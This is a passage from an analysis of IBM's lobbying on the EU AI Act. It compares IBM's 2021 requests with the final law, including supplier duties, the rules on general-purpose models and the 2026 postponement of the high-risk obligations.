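The case is much weaker if the employer instead buys a model that a supplier has pre-trained on a large body of text, and adapts it to rank CVs. As the provider, the employer would have to account for how the training data was collected and examine it for bias, but it may never have seen that data. IBM's argument was about customers who train systems "with their own data", but its proposed clause also covered pre-trained models.

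IBM accepted that suppliers should help their customers comply, and argued that its changes only spelled out what the Commission already intended. That argument is mostly right about who the provider is. Under the draft, a company that changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system would become its provider, and the original provider would lose that status. But the Commission had put the suppliers' duty to cooperate in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains an EU law but creates no obligations of its own. IBM wanted to write the exemption for suppliers into a binding article and leave cooperation in the recital. A large bank could probably obtain the information it needed through its contract with the supplier, but a small employer might have to accept standard terms. A better rule would make the customer the provider and also require suppliers to share what they know about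 their systems' data, tests and limitations.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found a related problem in the draft's bans. A vendor could try to avoid the ban on manipulative AI by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to reconfigure it. They expected vendors of social scoring systems to blame the authorities that used them, and the authorities to answer that the score had never fully decided the outcome. They were writing about banned practices, but a supplier and an employer could have the same dispute over a discriminatory ranking tool.

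The exclusion would also have served IBM's business, since IBM says many of its products are general-purpose tools. This does not make its argument wrong, but it may help explain why IBM drafted detailed wording on this issue and none on employment.

### Did IBM influence the draft?

IBM said in 2021 that it had "long called for" rules on high-risk uses rather than on the technology itself, and the draft broadly fits that description. The similarity is weak evidence that IBM influenced the draft, because others had proposed risk-based rules before IBM published its paper on 21 January 2020.

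One of them was Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government set up in 2018. It wanted requirements to increase with a system's potential for harm, from no special rules to a full or partial ban, according to BfDI, the German data protection commissioner. Fortune reported in October 2019 that the panel had called for EU-wide rules based on its recommendations.

The Commission's first drafts also predate IBM's paper. On 17 January 2020, *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition* (Drozdiak, 2020) reported on a leaked draft of the White Paper with binding requirements for "high-risk sectors". *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'* (Stolton, 2020) listed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications among the draft's five options. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial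 recognition*, a later version built on a text from December and carried the same date as IBM's paper. The Commission therefore cannot have got the idea from IBM's paper, although IBM could have influenced officials earlier and in private.

The leaked version included a possible temporary ban on facial recognition, which the version of 21 January dropped. This suited IBM, which had opposed blanket bans two months earlier, but nothing in these reports connects the change to IBM.

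There is better evidence that industry as a whole had some influence. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that members of the Commission's expert group described industry pressure that led the group to drop terms such as "red lines" from its recommendations. The Commission derived the draft's requirements for high-risk systems from the group's ethics guidelines. IBM was a member of the group, but this account does not single it out.

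Other parts of the draft owe little to AI lobbying. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius show that much of its wording comes from a 2008 EU decision on product safety. Self-assessment also had wide support. More than half of the consultation respondents who gave a view on enforcement wanted companies to assess their own risks beforehand and authorities to enforce the rules afterwards, and business associations were especially keen. CIPL (2021), a think tank on data policy, also found several of its own recommendations in the draft, and praised it for covering high-risk uses without regulating the technology itself, which is almost exactly what IBM said.

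The Commission adopted neither IBM's liability safe harbour nor its test that let companies set their own risk level. Of the ideas in IBM's 2020 paper, these were the most likely to be ones that few others had proposed, so adopting either would have been the clearest sign that IBM had shaped the draft.

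## What became of IBM's requests, 2021 to 2026

The adopted AI Act contains most of the wording changes IBM asked for in 2021, but IBM lost its main argument about general-purpose AI. Companies that supply general-purpose AI models now have duties even if no customer has used the model for anything risky. The strict rules for high-risk uses still do not apply in December 2026. The EU postponed them largely because technical standards were late, a problem IBM had warned about five years earlier.

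| IBM's request in 2021 | What the AI Act provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not demand error-free data | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Met |
| Do not demand that overseers "fully understand" a system | They must be able to "properly understand" it | Met |
| Ask for a standard before writing common specifications | The Commission has to do this | Met |
| Allow more than 24 months | 24 months for Annex III uses at first, then 40 after a 2026 amendment | Met, but only in 2026 |
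| Separate risky from harmless employment software | Exceptions for listed uses without significant risk | Mostly met |
| Narrow the definition of AI | Narrower, but without IBM's tests | Partly met |
| Create a single point of contact | One in each country, and one EU office for some systems | Partly met |
| Remove access to source code | Access remains, as a last resort | Refused, with a concession |
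| Exempt suppliers of tools and models | They have to help their customers comply | Refused |

### The smaller requests

A match between a request and the law does not prove IBM caused the change. The amendments on data (Article 10) and human oversight (Article 14) are easy to explain without IBM's influence, because any company that expected to comply had a reason to object to the original wording. Lawmakers also left out IBM's phrase about industry standards.

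Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own technical rules only after it has asked the European standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. This is what IBM wanted, and it also covers a case that IBM's wording did not, in which the standard is never delivered. The EU's 2023 machinery law contains a similar clause, so lawmakers may simply have reused an existing formula.

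IBM's request on the definition of AI had a more mixed result. The AI Act's definition now covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms that this excludes some software and even some automated decision-making. But the definition does not use IBM's proposed test of whether developers can predict the output, and it does not expressly exclude building blocks such as Watson Studio.

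The new wording closely follows an OECD definition, so the OECD is a likelier source than IBM. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), a paper by the European employers' federation, had also called the draft's definition too broad. The final version shares a weakness with IBM's proposal because it probably leaves out mortgage software that only follows fixed rules set by a bank's staff.

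Recruitment is still on the high-risk list, but Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people, using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, is never exempt. The interview scheduler from the hiring example would therefore probably be exempt, while the tool that ranks applicants would not. IBM had asked for this kind of distinction. But the exemption applies to every listed area, not just employment, and the Council had already narrowed the high-risk category in its 2022 position. BusinessEurope commended the Council for doing so.

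The supplier decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to document its reasoning before sale, register the system and show the assessment to authorities on request. This revives, on a small scale, IBM's 2020 idea that companies should assess their own level of risk. A supplier has a financial reason to call its screening software "preparatory", but authorities can check that claim.

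IBM wanted lawmakers to delete the authorities' power to access source code. Lawmakers kept it in Article 74, but only where the code is necessary to assess compliance and tests based on the supplier's data and documents have failed to settle the matter. The draft already contained the first condition. The second is a reasonable answer to IBM's concern about trade secrets, and it still lets authorities investigate further when those tests are not enough.

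The EU also partly addressed IBM's complaint about divided enforcement. Each country has to name a single point of contact, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, made the AI Office responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If IBM built a recruitment assistant on an IBM model, IBM would normally deal with the AI Office, but an employer that used the assistant would still answer to a national authority.

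The same amendment helped with bias testing, which IBM had said in 2020 it wanted both suppliers and their customers to carry out. A bank cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to that minority, and EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extended the exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

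### Suppliers of general-purpose tools

IBM asked that customers be treated as providers when they turn a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system, and Article 25 of the AI Act largely does this. For example, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties. The draft already took a similar approach, so the match is weak evidence of IBM's influence.

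Lawmakers did not give suppliers the exemption IBM wanted. Instead, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. In 2026, lawmakers added AI models to the products this rule covers. Free open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source.

The 2026 amendment also requires the original supplier of a repurposed system to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A small employer adapting someone else's system would need roughly the same things.

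This duty has a large gap, however, because it does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier could put that prohibition in its standard terms, and an employer that ignored it would have all the duties of a provider without much of the information needed to meet them. The separate duty to make a written agreement has no such exception, so the employer's position may depend on which duty applies.

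IBM made a better point in 2021 when it warned that a system might combine tools from several vendors with data from someone else, making it hard to say who the provider is. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank study, similarly finds that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing the roles more finely, according to whether a company builds foundation models, fine-tunes them, integrates them into products, or deploys them.

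### From uses to models

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. This works for software that ranks CVs, but a model that can write a cover letter, debug a program and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose.

The Council's first solution still depended on how AI systems might be used. The Council of the EU (2022) announced its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk system, and the Commission would work out the details later.

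ChatGPT's popularity took EU lawmakers by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The parliamentary briefing *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* records that by June 2023 Parliament wanted obligations for general-purpose AI and for generative models such as ChatGPT. In *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) saw problems with Parliament's approach, including its reliance on companies' own reports and the unpredictability of these systems.

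Lawmakers had a practical reason to regulate models as well as uses, since one flawed model can cause problems in hundreds of products. The Act's recitals also list dangers that have little to do with any declared use, such as making biological weapons easier to develop. A law based only on intended purpose would not cover that danger, because nobody sells a model for developing weapons of that kind.

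In May 2023, Christina Montgomery, IBM's privacy chief, urged the US Senate to regulate specific uses of AI and not the technology itself. Her advice was consistent with IBM's request to the EU two years before. This argument is good for the mortgage software, where the harm depends on what the bank does, but much weaker for a dangerous capability that anyone with access to the model can use.

Others made the same argument during the final negotiations. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement, technology associations complained that the proposed rules for models had unclear definitions and departed from a technology-neutral, risk-based approach. The joint statement does not show what IBM itself told the negotiators. France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, also opposed binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, arguing that the risks lie in how people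 apply AI. IBM's principle did not prevail despite their support.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks and criticizes corporate lobbying in Brussels, reported in February 2023 that Google and Microsoft had pressed officials to put the duties on companies that deploy general-purpose AI rather than on those that build it. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied similarly in 2022, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

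Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after what the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a history of the law, calls "protracted negotiations". Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Every supplier of such a model has to:

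- keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Suppliers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious risks and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties.

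The basic duties are fairly easy to reconcile with IBM's position, since IBM had accepted that suppliers should help their customers comply. The systemic-risk rules are a defeat for IBM, because they depend on a model's capabilities and the scale of its training, regardless of how the model is used.

IBM's own models are probably below the threshold. *EU AI Act* (Friedrich, 2025), a set of slides by an IBM standards executive, lists open-source Granite models with up to 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so the largest of these models would need about 49 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. The rules that departed furthest from IBM's principle may therefore place little burden on IBM, while applying to some of its larger competitors.

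### IBM's response to the law

IBM welcomed the Act despite the rules on models. On 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, IBM (2024) issued a statement in which Montgomery commended "comprehensive, smart AI legislation" and its risk-based approach. The statement did not mention general-purpose models. IBM also used it to advertise watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI and complying with AI laws. By then IBM could expect the Act to bring it revenue as well as compliance costs.

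In its September 2024 agenda for Europe, IBM asked the EU to make the Act work before adding more rules. It wanted authorities to help companies comply, not just enforce the law, and companies such as IBM to be "closely associated" with the work on codes and guidelines. It also argued for open AI development and for international standards instead of new common technical specifications. Jean-Marc Leclerc, who had co-written IBM's 2020 paper, still led its EU policy. He discussed risk-based regulation in *Tech-à-Tech Featuring IBM's Jean-Marc Leclerc*, a video by the trade association BSA.

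IBM then signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which came out in July 2025 and sets out ways to meet the duties in Chapter V. Friedrich describes the company as "an early signatory". Meta, which had also released its models openly, refused to sign. The duties became binding in August 2025 whether or not a company signed, and the code was a convenient way to comply, so IBM's signature does not mean that it had changed its mind about regulating models.

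### The delay

The 2024 Act gave providers of most high-risk systems 24 months to comply, a period IBM had called too short. Their duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Providers of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, had another year.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

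In slides from September 2025, Friedrich said that progress on the standards had been slow at first, with "(too) many discussions", and that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement. He warned that the standards might not be available in time and wanted the authorities to give some direction if that happened. He did not ask for a postponement, which he noted would need a new law. The slides came out before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so they do not show whether IBM supported it.

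Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. The main dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

These dates are 40 and 48 months after the Act entered into force. Lawmakers said that the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late, which is close to the reasoning IBM gave in 2021. IBM's warning was a good forecast, although IBM never said how much time would be enough. The missed deadlines are enough to explain the postponement without any influence from IBM.

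IBM had wanted the Commission to wait for standards that companies help to write, and this approach also contributed to the delay. Friedrich's slides describe IBM as deeply involved in standards work. The Commission could have considered writing common specifications once the deadlines had passed, but MLex reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that it was not planning to. Waiting probably gives companies rules that are easier to follow, but it also leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's main protections for another 16 months.

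The Omnibus made few changes to the high-risk requirements themselves. It narrowed the definition of a safety component so that AI which only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not become high-risk. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. In the legal critique *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

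More time will help only if the standards are published before the deadline. The Commission requested standards on ten topics, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management. The others, including those on data quality and human oversight, were still in development with 14 months left.
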